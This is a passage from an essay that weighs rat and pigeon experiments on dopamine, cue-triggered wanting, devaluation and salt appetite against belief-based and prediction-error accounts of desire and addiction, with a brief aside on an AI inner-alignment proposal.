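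The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in his unpublished paper *Liking versus Wanting* that this result supports directly formed goals. A person who has been ill after eating something usually feels disgusted just thinking about the food. If the rat decided what to do by imagining the sugar and reacting to the thought, it too should stop pulling the chain before tasting the sugar again. Since it doesn't, Carruthers infers that the sight of the chain, the belief that pulling it brings food, and a value stored from past meals together create the goal directly, without any anticipation of pleasure.

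The result fits the direct account well. Under Holton and Berridge's rule, a setting changes only when the creature takes another sample, and the value of the sugar changed only when the rats tasted it. Some part of each rat had already registered the illness, since the rats immediately performed the last action before the sugar less often. But this information did not affect the first action until the rat drank again. This is hard to explain if the rat's desire for sugar depends on everything it has learned about sugar.

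But a narrower belief could explain the rat's behavior. Suppose the rat believes only that the sugar tastes good. The illness has changed how the sugar will taste, but the rat can't discover this until it tastes the sugar again. It then corrects the belief and loses its instrumental desire for the sugar. Balleine and Dickinson's explanation is similar. They propose that the illness leaves a hidden association between sugar and sickness, and that the rat learns the sugar's new value from the unpleasant experience of drinking it. Holton and Berridge cite later work by Dickinson and Balleine when they describe the belief-based design, the rival to their own.

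Another difficulty is that Carruthers conflates two kinds of motivation by treating the rats' behaviour as an example of incentive salience. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) distinguish the two in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*. One kind depends on learning the outcome's value by experience, as in the rats that had to taste the sugar again. The other comes from cues that the animal associates with the outcome, and it adjusts to hunger or thirst without any such experience. Incentive salience belongs to the second kind.

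The experiments favour the direct account over any view on which an animal's wants follow from everything it knows, but they don't rule out a narrow belief about taste. The state the experiments reveal is also probably not the one that Holton and Berridge think drives addicts.

### Why craving is not a habit

Rats form habits. After long training, they often keep pressing a lever for a devalued food even after tasting it again. Some researchers think that drug-taking develops in the same way, which would explain why an addict's wish to stop has so little effect.

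Holton and Berridge object that the habit account of addiction gets the role of attention backwards. Habits tend to take over when someone is thinking about something else. A smoker may reach for a cigarette without noticing, and Holton and Berridge accept that this is a habit. But for an addict who is trying to stop, the most dangerous thing is to think attentively about the drug. Addicts also take drugs with full awareness and against their own judgment of what is best, unlike people carrying out ordinary habits such as tying their shoelaces.

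Carruthers adds that habits are easy to resist once noticed, though noticing them is hard. Someone reciting the alphabet can stop in the middle without distress if she remembers to. But an addict who can't get the drug becomes anxious and frustrated, and may make elaborate plans to obtain it. If he normally injects the drug but can only snort it, he will snort it, and this can satisfy the urge completely. So he wants the drug and not just the familiar routine of taking it.

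Frustration is only weak evidence of desire, because a person might be upset when a routine is interrupted without wanting what it leads to. The change from injecting to snorting is much better evidence, since it passes the blocked-action test. Carruthers offers it as an observation and cites no experiment, but Redish also remarks that addicts are very flexible in how they find drugs. This flexibility counts against habit but not against prediction, so Redish can accept it. An agent that predicts reward from the drug would also look for new ways to get it.

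Although Holton and Berridge reject the habit account, they don't think cravings are ordinary desires. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg can weigh this against other things she wants. A craving leads to action unless the person stops it, rather than being an input to her deliberation. This makes it more like an intention, although it can conflict with what she has decided to do. People can often stop a craving for a while, as smokers do when they put off the urge to smoke until a flight is over.

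## Animal experiments on cues, dopamine and harmful outcomes

In Holton and Berridge's model, dopamine both forms lasting desires and strengthens desire in the moment. The older experiments test only the second effect, because they change dopamine after the animal has finished learning.

### Amphetamine and a cue for sugar

Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, trained rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, while the other lever did nothing. In separate sessions, with both levers locked, a light on the sugar lever came on for 30 seconds, followed by three free pellets. The rats had 50 of these pairings. A control group saw the light just as often, but at times unrelated to the pellets.

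Before each test, the experimenters injected amphetamine or a drug-free solution into the nucleus accumbens. Pressing the levers no longer delivered sugar, and the light came on from time to time whatever the rat did. Even without the drug, the rats pressed the sugar lever more while the light was on. Amphetamine strengthened this effect, more so at higher doses, and pressing reached up to nearly 400 per cent of the baseline. When the light went off, pressing fell back to about the rate without the drug. Amphetamine slightly increased pressing while the light was off, but mostly on the lever that had never delivered sugar, which suggests mild restlessness. In the control group, the light made no difference to the drug's effect.

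The light was on the lever, so it may simply have drawn the rats there. Wyvell and Berridge therefore gave another group a sound from a speaker on the wall. Amphetamine more than doubled these rats' pressing of the sugar lever during the sound, but had no effect on their pressing in silence or during a different sound that never came before sugar.

The design rules out several explanations. The rats got no sugar during the test, so they couldn't have learned that sugar was better with amphetamine. Pressing didn't turn on the cue, so the cue couldn't have rewarded pressing. The rats had never been able to press while the cue was on, so they had no habit of pressing during it.

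A second experiment tested whether amphetamine made sugar more pleasant. Rats rhythmically stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human infants react in related ways. When the experimenters ran a bittersweet mixture into the mouths of 11 rats, amphetamine did not increase the positive reactions and, if anything, reduced them. The experimenters use these reactions as their main measure of "liking", which can occur without any conscious feeling (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*).

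But a rat can expect more sugar without liking it more. Wyvell and Berridge reply that an expectation would have continued after the cue ended, whereas the extra pressing stopped when the cue did. This doesn't rule out an expectation that depends on the cue, which would also stop at that point. In McClure and colleagues' model, amphetamine could enlarge the error signal at the cue and so make the rat more ready to do whatever it was considering.

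A better reason to doubt the belief account here is that the cue had always signaled free sugar. A rat that expected more of it should have gone to the dish and waited instead of pressing. The belief account could still explain some extra pressing if the rat took the cue as a sign that sugar was available in general, by pressing as well as for free. But the drug would also have to strengthen that belief for exactly as long as the cue lasted.

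*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes another attempt to separate prediction from wanting. Rats learned that one cue was followed by a second cue and then sugar. Once the first cue appeared, a rat could predict the rest, so a drug that amplified prediction errors should mainly affect the response to that cue. A drug that amplified wanting should mainly affect the response to the second cue, which is closest to the sugar. Amphetamine and earlier drug exposure mainly strengthened brain responses to the second cue, which suggests that they amplified wanting. According to the paper's discussion, this conclusion is weaker if the two cues did not separate prediction from wanting.

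Wyvell and Berridge also mention early signs that rats with a history of stimulant exposure over-respond to a sugar cue. Their follow-up experiment the next year confirmed this and found that the effect persists after ten days without the drug. A rat learns nothing about sugar from amphetamine injections, so the effect is hard to explain as a new belief about sugar. The injections seem to have made the rats respond more strongly to a cue whose meaning they had already learned. This doesn't quite fit Holton and Berridge's rule either, because their A-signal raises the setting for whatever the animal is consuming at that moment.

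Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction centers on this lasting change. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, repeated exposure makes the dopamine system of vulnerable individuals over-responsive to drugs and their cues, and it stays that way long after drug use ends. The evidence is less consistent for opioids than for stimulants. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) reviews studies in which rats given morphine or heroin were sometimes less motivated to get food soon afterwards, but more motivated after a longer break. Some studies found no such increase.

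At least one chemical besides dopamine has this effect. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* (2006) reports that injecting a stress-related chemical into the nucleus accumbens made rats press a lever more during a sugar cue, but not at other times.

### Rats with almost no dopamine

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, took the opposite approach and removed dopamine by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres. They gave ten control rats a harmless injection. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless tube-fed. Berridge and Robinson reported results only for the 12 rats that refused all food for 17 days after surgery. Eight of these had lost more than 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum,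 a large region next to the nucleus accumbens, and three had lost more than 99 per cent in both regions.

When sugar water ran into their mouths, the damaged rats made as many "liking" reactions as the controls, and both groups made more to a stronger solution. The damaged rats also reacted normally to bitter quinine. A sedative that normally increases "liking" did so in both groups.

The damaged rats could also learn a new dislike. The experimenters gave eight of them and seven controls an unfamiliar sweet drink, followed each time by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, both groups responded to the drink with fewer tongue movements and more gaping, and the groups did not differ. Of the three rats with the most severe damage, one still made as many positive reactions as before, but all three made more negative ones.

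These rats had eaten food all their lives, so they hadn't stopped eating because they had failed to learn about it. Without dopamine, knowing and liking food no longer motivated them to eat. This counts against the theory that dopamine matters only for learning. The results show that appetite can disappear while "liking" survives, but not how often this happens, because the experimenters selected rats that wouldn't eat.

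A critic can reply that dopamine loss impairs movement and effort generally, and that making a face at sugar takes less effort than going to get it. The learning test is also narrow, because learning to dislike a taste differs from learning that a cue predicts food. Berridge and Robinson leave open whether rats without dopamine can learn to like something more. A prediction-error theorist could therefore accept every result and still hold that animals need dopamine to learn what leads to reward.

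Both the amphetamine and the toxin changed the strength of a motivation the rats already had, so neither experiment shows that dopamine can create a new one.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons without any reward

Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, tested this in rats that never received food, water or a drug as a reward. The rats' dopamine neurons made a light-sensitive protein, so a laser shining through an implanted fibre could make the neurons fire. In each of the 25 pairings per session, a lamp and a tone came on for seven seconds, and the laser stimulated the neurons during the last five.

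The rats soon began to move about whenever the cue came on, and late in training they usually started moving before the laser came on. Another group, which received the cue and the laser about 80 seconds apart, didn't learn to respond to the cue, and the laser alone didn't make them move either. In another experiment, one second of stimulation per trial was enough for learning.

What the rats learned depended on which dopamine neurons the laser stimulated. Saunders and colleagues compared two neighbouring midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, with eight rats in each paired group.

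| What the rat did | Ventral tegmental area | Substantia nigra |
|---|---|---|
| Moved when the cue came on | Yes | Yes, sooner and faster |
| Approached the lamp | Yes | Almost never |
| Pressed a lever to turn on the cue | Yes | No |
| Pressed a lever for the stimulation itself | Yes | Yes |

Rats in the ventral tegmental group came within an inch of the lamp while it was lit. Those in the substantia nigra group moved vigorously but in circles. The cue still became attractive when the experimenters stimulated only the ventral tegmental neurons that project to the core of the nucleus accumbens, but not when they stimulated those that project to its outer shell.

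Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a reward signal alone can create motivation. The lamp had never been paired with anything good except the stimulation, and the rats came to approach it and work for it. But the rats would also press a lever for the stimulation itself, so the stimulation may have served as a reward. On the belief account, the rats approached the lamp because they had learned that it predicted stimulation.

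The last two rows of the table make this explanation less convincing. Rats in both groups worked for the stimulation and learned when it was coming. If a cue became attractive just because it predicted something the rat would work for, the cue for substantia nigra stimulation should have become attractive too. The belief account needs some further difference between the two kinds of stimulation to explain why it didn't.

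Another possible explanation is that the approach was a habit created by accidental reward. A rat may have happened to look towards the lamp just before the laser came on, and the stimulation would then have strengthened that movement. This doesn't easily explain why the rats pressed a separate lever to turn on the cue, which was a new action. But the lever pressing doesn't rule out accidental reward, because the cue itself had come to activate dopamine neurons, and this activity might have strengthened whatever the rat had just done.

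Other results from the study are a problem for the direct account, or at least for Holton and Berridge's version of it. Late in training, Saunders and colleagues left out the laser on a quarter of the trials. Dopamine activity dipped when the laser was due, just as it does when expected food fails to arrive, so the rats' brains had come to expect the stimulation. The experimenters then showed the cue 25 times without the laser in a single session, after which the rats responded to it no more than they had in their first session of training.

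The strawberry model doesn't predict this. Suppose the laser acts as an artificial A-signal. The cue doesn't benefit the rat, so the mean in its desire formation system stays at 0, while each burst of stimulation adds to the setting in its consumption system. When the cue appears without the laser, the correction is 0 − 0 = 0, so the setting should stay where it is. An ordinary prediction-error rule fits better, because the missing stimulation produces a negative error that lowers the stored value. Holton and Berridge could let the desire formation system keep a running average of its own A-signals, but the system would then be predicting those signals.

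The rapid loss of responding doesn't prove that the motivation had gone. Animals often start responding again some time after such a session, so the learning may have been suppressed rather than erased. The laser also produces an artificial pattern of activity, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, although the activity evoked by five seconds of laser looked similar to the activity when the same rats drank sugar water.

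### A rod that gives shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, asked whether brain stimulation could attract rats to something painful. They used a laser to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a particular thing. For some rats this was sugar and for others cocaine, and each group came to pursue only the one paired with the laser. For a third group it was a rod that gave painful shocks, and these rats repeatedly touched it and shocked themselves.

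The laser stimulated the amygdala, not dopamine neurons, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about dopamine. Warlow and colleagues looked for a connection by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in distant brain regions 90 minutes after the rats had earned sugar or cocaine or touched the rod. They conclude that the stimulation recruits the same dopamine-related circuits whether rats pursue reward or pain.

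The result matters for the belief account only if the rats expected the shock. A rat touching the rod for the first time has no reason to expect one, but a rat that has already been shocked several times does. Repeated contact therefore makes ignorance unlikely, though still possible, because the stimulation might have prevented the rats from learning about the shock or dulled the pain. The central amygdala is a plausible place for such interference because it takes part in fear as well as reward (Warlow and Berridge, 2021, *Incentive motivation*) and contains several types of cell with different roles. A separate sign of expectation, such as a rat flinching before it touched the rod, would be better evidence.

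Even a rat that expected the shock might have thought the stimulation was worth it. The rat would then want the rod as a means to the stimulation, much as someone might accept an injection to get a painkiller. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that rats won't work for the stimulation alone, or that they keep touching the rod when the laser no longer follows. So the fact that the rats kept going back isn't enough to establish Berridge's claim that incentive salience can create desires for outcomes an animal predicts will be bad.

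A cocaine experiment provides clearer evidence about what the rats knew. After rats had learned to take cocaine, the experimenters put an electrified floor in their way. The rats cut back, so they had evidently learned about the shock. The experimenters then presented a cue for cocaine, regardless of what the rats were doing, and the rats began to seek the drug again even though the floor was still electrified. A dopamine blocker in the core of the nucleus accumbens weakened this effect, and amphetamine strengthened it.

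These rats knew the floor would shock them, but they may not have thought that crossing it was bad on balance. The cue might have reminded them of cocaine and raised the value they expected from it enough to outweigh the shock. The experiment shows that a cue can overcome a known deterrent, but it doesn't show that the rats wanted something they expected to be worthless.

### Approaching the cue and losing the food

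In the cocaine experiment, the cue had the strongest effect on the rats that had been most attracted to a food cue in an earlier test. Psychologists call this attraction sign-tracking because the animal goes to the sign of the food instead of the place where the food will arrive.

Animals can lose food by sign-tracking. In an experiment that Williams and Williams reported in 1969, a disc lit up for a few seconds before grain arrived, but if the pigeon pecked the disc, the light went out and no grain came. Many of the pigeons still pecked the disc repeatedly and lost much of the food they could have had by not pecking.

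The birds may have kept pecking because the light still predicted grain, which followed it on every trial when they held back. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they wanted to peck even though they knew it was pointless. If a bird pecks on half the trials, food follows the light half the time, and a prediction-error rule will keep the light's stored value at about half the value of the grain. That is enough to keep the bird pecking if pigeons naturally tend to peck at whatever predicts grain. If the bird pecked on every trial, the light's value would drop, the bird would peck less, and the grain would return.

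This explanation uses a prediction of food, but it differs from the belief account because the bird doesn't peck to get grain. The earlier table of tests implies that the result doesn't support a direct desire for food either. The pigeons do show that a learned prediction can produce behaviour without a plan for getting the thing predicted.

Flagel and colleagues (2011) used differences between rats to separate learning that a cue predicts food from being attracted to the cue. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a dish, whether or not the rat had touched the lever. Rats from one selectively bred line went to the lever and gnawed it, while rats from another went to the dish and waited, a behavior psychologists call goal-tracking. Both kinds of rat responded when the lever appeared, so both had learned that it predicted food.

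Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens as the rats learned. The release shifted from the pellet to the lever in the sign-trackers, as expected under the prediction-error theory. It didn't shift in the goal-trackers, although they predicted the food just as well. The experimenters also trained rats on a drug that blocks dopamine, and later tested them without it. The goal-trackers had learned their response, but the sign-trackers had not.

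So a rat can learn that a cue predicts food without the usual dopamine signal, but becoming attracted to the cue seems to depend on that signal. This supports Berridge's view that dopamine makes cues attractive. It does not show that sign-trackers have wants while goal-trackers have only beliefs, because the food dish is also a cue and may attract goal-trackers. In *Which Cue to "Want?"*, Mahler and Berridge found that stimulating opioid receptors in the central amygdala intensified a rat's attraction to whichever cue it already preferred. The comparison is also limited because the two lines were bred for different responses to a new environment, so they probably differ in more than how they learn about food.

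### The prediction-error reply

Defenders of the prediction-error theory can explain most of these results by adding assumptions to it. The goal-trackers might use model-based learning, which doesn't need a stored value for the lever, while the sign-trackers use model-free learning, which does. The laser in Saunders and colleagues' study might have produced an artificial prediction error that raised the stored value of the lamp. Amphetamine might briefly increase the influence of a stored value on action. Only experiments in which an animal suddenly wants something it has always disliked, as with salt, are clearly hard to explain this way.

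None of these additions is unreasonable, but a theory that needs one rule for how predictions form and another for how strongly they motivate the animal already includes much of Berridge's account of wanting.

There is less direct evidence about drugs than the theory's popularity suggests. When Keiflin and Janak reviewed the field in 2015, experiments supported a causal role for dopamine prediction errors in learning about natural rewards, but nobody had explicitly tested this role in drug addiction.

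### What dopamine encodes

Both sides have usually assumed that the dopamine signal carries a single quantity, the prediction error. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) argue that it carries much more. In one experiment they cite, dopamine neurons responded when rats received a different flavour of milk from the one they expected, even though the rats liked both flavours equally. The milk was therefore no better or worse than they expected.

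Another experiment tested whether dopamine helps rats learn connections that have no value at the time. Rats first learned, without food, that one neutral cue comes before another. The experimenters then presented a third cue together with the first, again followed by the second. Rats normally learn little about the third cue because the first already predicts the second, an effect called blocking. But when the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the second cue appeared, the rats did learn that the third cue predicted it. This learning only showed later, after the second cue had been paired with food and the rats began to look for food in response to the third cue too. Suppressing the dopamine neurons prevented rats from learning such connections.

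Here the dopamine signal seems to have created something much like a belief. The rats learned that one thing follows another and used this information when it became useful. Further work from Schoenbaum's laboratory found that a cue that rats had linked to food in this indirect way had no value of its own. The rats would look for food when they heard it but wouldn't press a lever to turn it on. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, however, rats pressed a lever to turn on a cue that had come with dopamine stimulation. It isn't clear why stimulation gave the rats useful information in one case and made a cue attractive in the other.

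Kahnt and Schoenbaum's view is hard to reconcile with Holton and Berridge's simple A-signal, which carries no information about its cause. If dopamine signals also reflect which reward arrived, the brain has more information to use in assigning credit. A drug that floods the system could still make the brain assign credit wrongly, but a lack of information in the signal would no longer explain the mistake.

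Other researchers have proposed different functions for dopamine. Among those Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite, Jeong and colleagues (2022) hold that dopamine release conveys which events cause which, and Coddington and colleagues (2023) hold that it adjusts how fast an animal learns from its actions. Kutlu and colleagues (2021) think it signals how striking an event is. Lee and colleagues (2024) instead defend a version of the standard theory in which different neurons compute errors about different features of a situation, which would explain why the neurons don't all behave alike.

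Some of the classic evidence may also be misleading. Coddington and Dudman (2018), in *The timing of action determines reward prediction signals*, found that dopamine activity during learning was the sum of two responses, one to the cue and one to the start of a movement. As animals learn, they begin to move at a more consistent time after the cue, so the two responses line up and their sum looks like a prediction error. Both responses depend on how much reward the animal expects, so prediction is still involved, but a recording can resemble the error formula even if the neurons didn't compute it.

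Dopamine also contributes to learning about danger. When animals learn that a cue no longer brings a shock, neurons near the middle of the ventral tegmental area behave more like error signals, while those nearer the sides respond more to how striking the event is. Inhibiting either group slows the loss of fear.

Where dopamine acts may explain much of the disagreement. Fraser, Pribut and colleagues report that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra reinforce actions through separable psychological processes, consistent with the difference Saunders and colleagues found for cues. If dopamine's effect depends on where it arrives, the same signal could create predictions in some circuits and attraction in others. The direct account requires only one pathway that creates desires without first creating a belief, and the path from the ventral tegmental area to the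 core of the nucleus accumbens is currently the best candidate.

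## Wanting what was never rewarded: the salt experiments

Rats that touch an electrified rod, or cross an electrified floor for cocaine, may have found the shock worth it. A clearer test would use an outcome that has only ever been unpleasant, and check whether an animal comes to want it before discovering that it has become good. Salt makes this test possible because rats normally dislike very salty water, but seek salt and enjoy it when they are short of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so experimenters can control when a rat first becomes short of it.

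Earlier experiments had shown that rats remember where salt is and use this knowledge when they need salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were later empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt water, and normal rats preferred the other. But a sodium-deprived rat might return to the salt compartment only to relieve an unpleasant state, without finding the place attractive.

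### Three tones and three levers

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, while rats learned about three tones. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, one tone was followed by a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, another by sugar water, and the third by nothing. During training, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that produced a salt appetite overnight. When they next played the salt tone, without any salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly as they did to the sugar tone.

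The firing wasn't a by-product of approaching the cue, because the cue was a diffuse sound that a rat can't walk up to. But a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, so it is hard to tell from firing alone whether dislike has turned into attraction.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave 12 rats a cue they could approach, a metal lever that came out of the wall with a sound. A 9 per cent salt solution then flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Each rat had at least 50 pairings. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

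The day after the injections, the experimenters presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They didn't become keener on the sugar lever, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more interested in levers generally.

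The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. They now made about 40 times as many "liking" reactions to it as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgust reactions. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though their last taste of the strong solution had been pleasant. But they had been able to drink a weaker salt solution in the meantime, and may have learned from that.

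### Why one stored number isn't enough

Suppose that training gave the salt lever a stored value of −1. Under a simple prediction-error rule, this value can become positive only after the rat tastes the salt again and finds it better than expected, but the rats approached the lever before that happened. If salt appetite instead made stored values more influential, as amphetamine might, the rats should have run away from the lever faster, because its value was still −1.

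Holton and Berridge's strawberry-eating creature has the same problem. A series of disgusting samples should leave it with a negative setting for the food, and regaining its appetite wouldn't turn that into a desire.

*Reward Bases* describes a model that does better by learning a separate value for each type of reward and weighting these values by the animal's present needs. For example, the salt lever might have a value of 1 for salt and 0 for sugar. If the weight on salt is −1 normally and +2 during a shortage, the lever's total value goes from −1 to +2 without any new learning. The salt experiments therefore count against a single stored value for each cue, but not against stored values in general.

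The rats might also have learned about salt from their ordinary food. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, points out that they may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and that some of their food probably tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that salty food is good when they are short of salt, and generalised this to the strong solution. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth testing. To rule it out, experimenters would have to control the rats' salt intake from birth.

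### A factor for the state of the body

Berridge's own group explains the change by separating what the rat has learned from how much that learning motivates it now. In the model of Zhang and colleagues (2009), a factor called kappa (κ) stands for the state of the body and changes the learned reward, r, when the cue appears:

present value of the cue = modified reward + discounted value of the next situation

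The model has two versions of the modified reward:

multiplicative: modified reward = κ × r

additive: modified reward = r + log κ

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1. Both versions then give r, and the model reduces to ordinary temporal difference learning. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it towards 0.

Suppose r is −1 for the salt lever, nothing of value follows the salt, and the shortage raises κ to 4. The multiplicative version gives 4 × −1 = −4, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. No positive κ can change the sign. The additive version adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, to −1. The result is +0.39, so the lever becomes attractive. If the appetite were weaker, with κ at 2, the result would be about −0.31, and the rat would still avoid the lever, though less strongly.

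Multiplying by a negative number would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the rat's preferences. If three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting solution the best one. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so all three become attractive and the order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues think adding is more realistic.

Because the model leaves the stored value unchanged, it can also explain why the lever lost its attraction once sodium was back to normal. κ returns to 1, and the learned dislike reappears. But the theorist has to choose between the two versions according to the situation and can choose κ to fit the result, so the model is more a compact description of the change than an explanation of it.

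The formula also needs information that r doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, so a shortage of salt doesn't make the sugar lever more attractive. But a value of −1 could also have come from a bitter taste. To apply the κ for salt to the right lever, the rat's brain must have stored the fact that this lever goes with salt.

### A disagreement in a footnote

Holton and Berridge disagree about what the rats acquired when they first tasted the solution. Holton is tempted to think that they formed a dispositional desire for it, which stayed inactive until they ran short of salt. Berridge finds it much more plausible that they learned only that the solution tastes salty and nasty, and that this sensory knowledge produced a dispositional desire later, when the rats ran short of salt.

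On Holton's reading, the salt is like the sweet, dry fruit that a creature short of water should remember but not eat. But the fruit benefited the creature, while the salt disgusted the rats, so Holton has to assume that the desire formation system registered a benefit that the rats neither enjoyed nor needed at the time. He also needs a separate explanation of why the rats fled from the lever, because a blocked desire would explain only why they didn't approach it.

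Berridge's reading explains the flight more easily, but it somewhat weakens the model they share. If the rats only learned a fact about taste, their desire for salt came from that knowledge and a new bodily state, not from a reward signal.

The two authors say that to settle the matter, we would need to know whether the first tasting produced an A-signal (a dopamine response). If there was no signal, that would count against Holton, but a signal would be harder to interpret, because a flavour can produce one just by being unexpected.

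The brain measurements from 2013 don't settle this, because they show activity at the later test. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in 21 other rats. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, the salt lever and the new appetite together raised Fos to more than four times the normal level. The appetite alone had no significant effect there. This fits a role for dopamine at the moment of wanting, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. Rats may be able to want salt without dopamine in that region, even if it is needed to make a learned cue for salt attractive.

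Dopamine responses to food cues change quickly with appetite. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that when rats had eaten enough to devalue a food reward, its cue triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, even though the cue and food had not been paired again. But rats have been full before, so tests during a first salt shortage give stronger evidence that they can revalue a cue without relevant experience.

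### Knowing what is coming without knowing its value

Dayan and Berridge (2014) develop Berridge's side of the argument in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. They distinguish an outcome's identity, such as saltiness, from its remembered value, such as nastiness. The rat has learned that the lever predicts saltiness, and when the lever appears, the rat's brain evaluates saltiness according to the body's current state.

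They call this process model-based, but ordinary model-based choice also needs a value for the predicted outcome, and the rats' only memories of intense saltiness were unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge's simplest suggestion for where the new value comes from is Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which the cue activates some of the brain's sensory machinery for the outcome. The rats then respond to the lever partly as they would to salt, which would explain why they nibbled a piece of metal that had never been salty. The substitution is only partial. For example, when a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival predicts food, it grooms the newcomer and doesn't try to eat it.

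Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about controlling future artificial agents, proposed a more specific mechanism in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). Signals from the taste buds train part of the brain to recognise the patterns of activity that come before the taste of salt. The lever later evokes the same patterns, and an innate circuit detects them. If the body is short of sodium, the circuit sends a reward signal, so the rat is rewarded for expecting salt before it tastes it. On this proposal, a reward signal helps create the wanting, but the rat doesn't need to believe that salt will be rewarding.

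Byrnes connected this with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained agent to pursue the goal its designers intended. Evolution seems to have given rats the goal of seeking salt in a shortage before they had experienced one. Byrnes suggested that designers might do something similar by training a monitor to recognise what an agent is thinking about, and rewarding the agent for thinking about the right things. He thought the idea was worth exploring but didn't claim it would work.

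Byrnes also argued that standard machine learning algorithms couldn't do what the rats did, because an agent that learns about reward only from past rewards has to be rewarded for salt before it pursues it. He later clarified that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that can use its true reward function to evaluate hypothetical outcomes. An agent with separate values for salt and sugar could also adapt at once if its designers built in the right weights. Byrnes has since marked the essay as deprecated, partly because he had described the rats as carrying out a foresighted plan, when nibbling the lever was pointless because the lever had never delivered any salt.

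### Why other rats had to taste again

Rats in the devaluation experiments kept pressing a lever for a food at the same rate until they had tasted the food again. Dayan and Berridge suggest that planning an action may rely on the remembered value of its outcome, which only tasting it again can correct, whereas a response to a cue can use the outcome's identity directly.

In his later essay, Byrnes emphasises time instead. The salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted, whereas a rat working for food has to press a lever, walk to the food and open a flap. Byrnes thinks that specific bodily predictions, such as the expectation of salt, fade over a few seconds or a few steps, while a general prediction of value extends further back. He cites an early experiment by Balleine in which rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap. Anthony Dickinson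 had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

Another experiment that Byrnes describes, by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983), tested whether a salt shortage makes rats choose an action because it leads to salt. In simplified form, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind the other. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt door opened by itself. The experimenters later made the rats short of salt and sealed the doors. The shortage affected how much the rats pressed the lever, but both groups pressed equally often, whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. The salt appetite seems to have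 made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, without directing them to the action that used to provide it.

This limits what the salt lever experiment can show about desire. The rats wanted to approach the lever, but nobody tested whether they would have found another route to the salt.

A defender of the belief account can still say that the rats expected to enjoy the salt. Before they had tasted salt in the new state, more than 80 per cent of them licked their lips or paws at the salt lever, which may show that they anticipated pleasure. But they approached the lever within seconds of its first appearance, and the licking came towards the end of its presentations. If anticipated pleasure drew them to the lever, they showed no sign of it until later. The simpler explanation is that they knew the lever meant salt, and in their new state this knowledge made the lever attractive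 without any belief that the salt would be rewarding.

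## Human craving and the case for a belief account

Human addicts seem to offer the most direct test of whether someone can want a thing without believing that it will be good, because they can report what they expect, unlike a rat that nibbles a salt lever. The test is hard to run, though, because a defender of the belief account can always suppose that a person has a cruder prediction besides the beliefs she reports. People also tend to describe their cravings some time after acting on them, when their view of what they wanted may have changed.

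### Wanting a drug after giving it up

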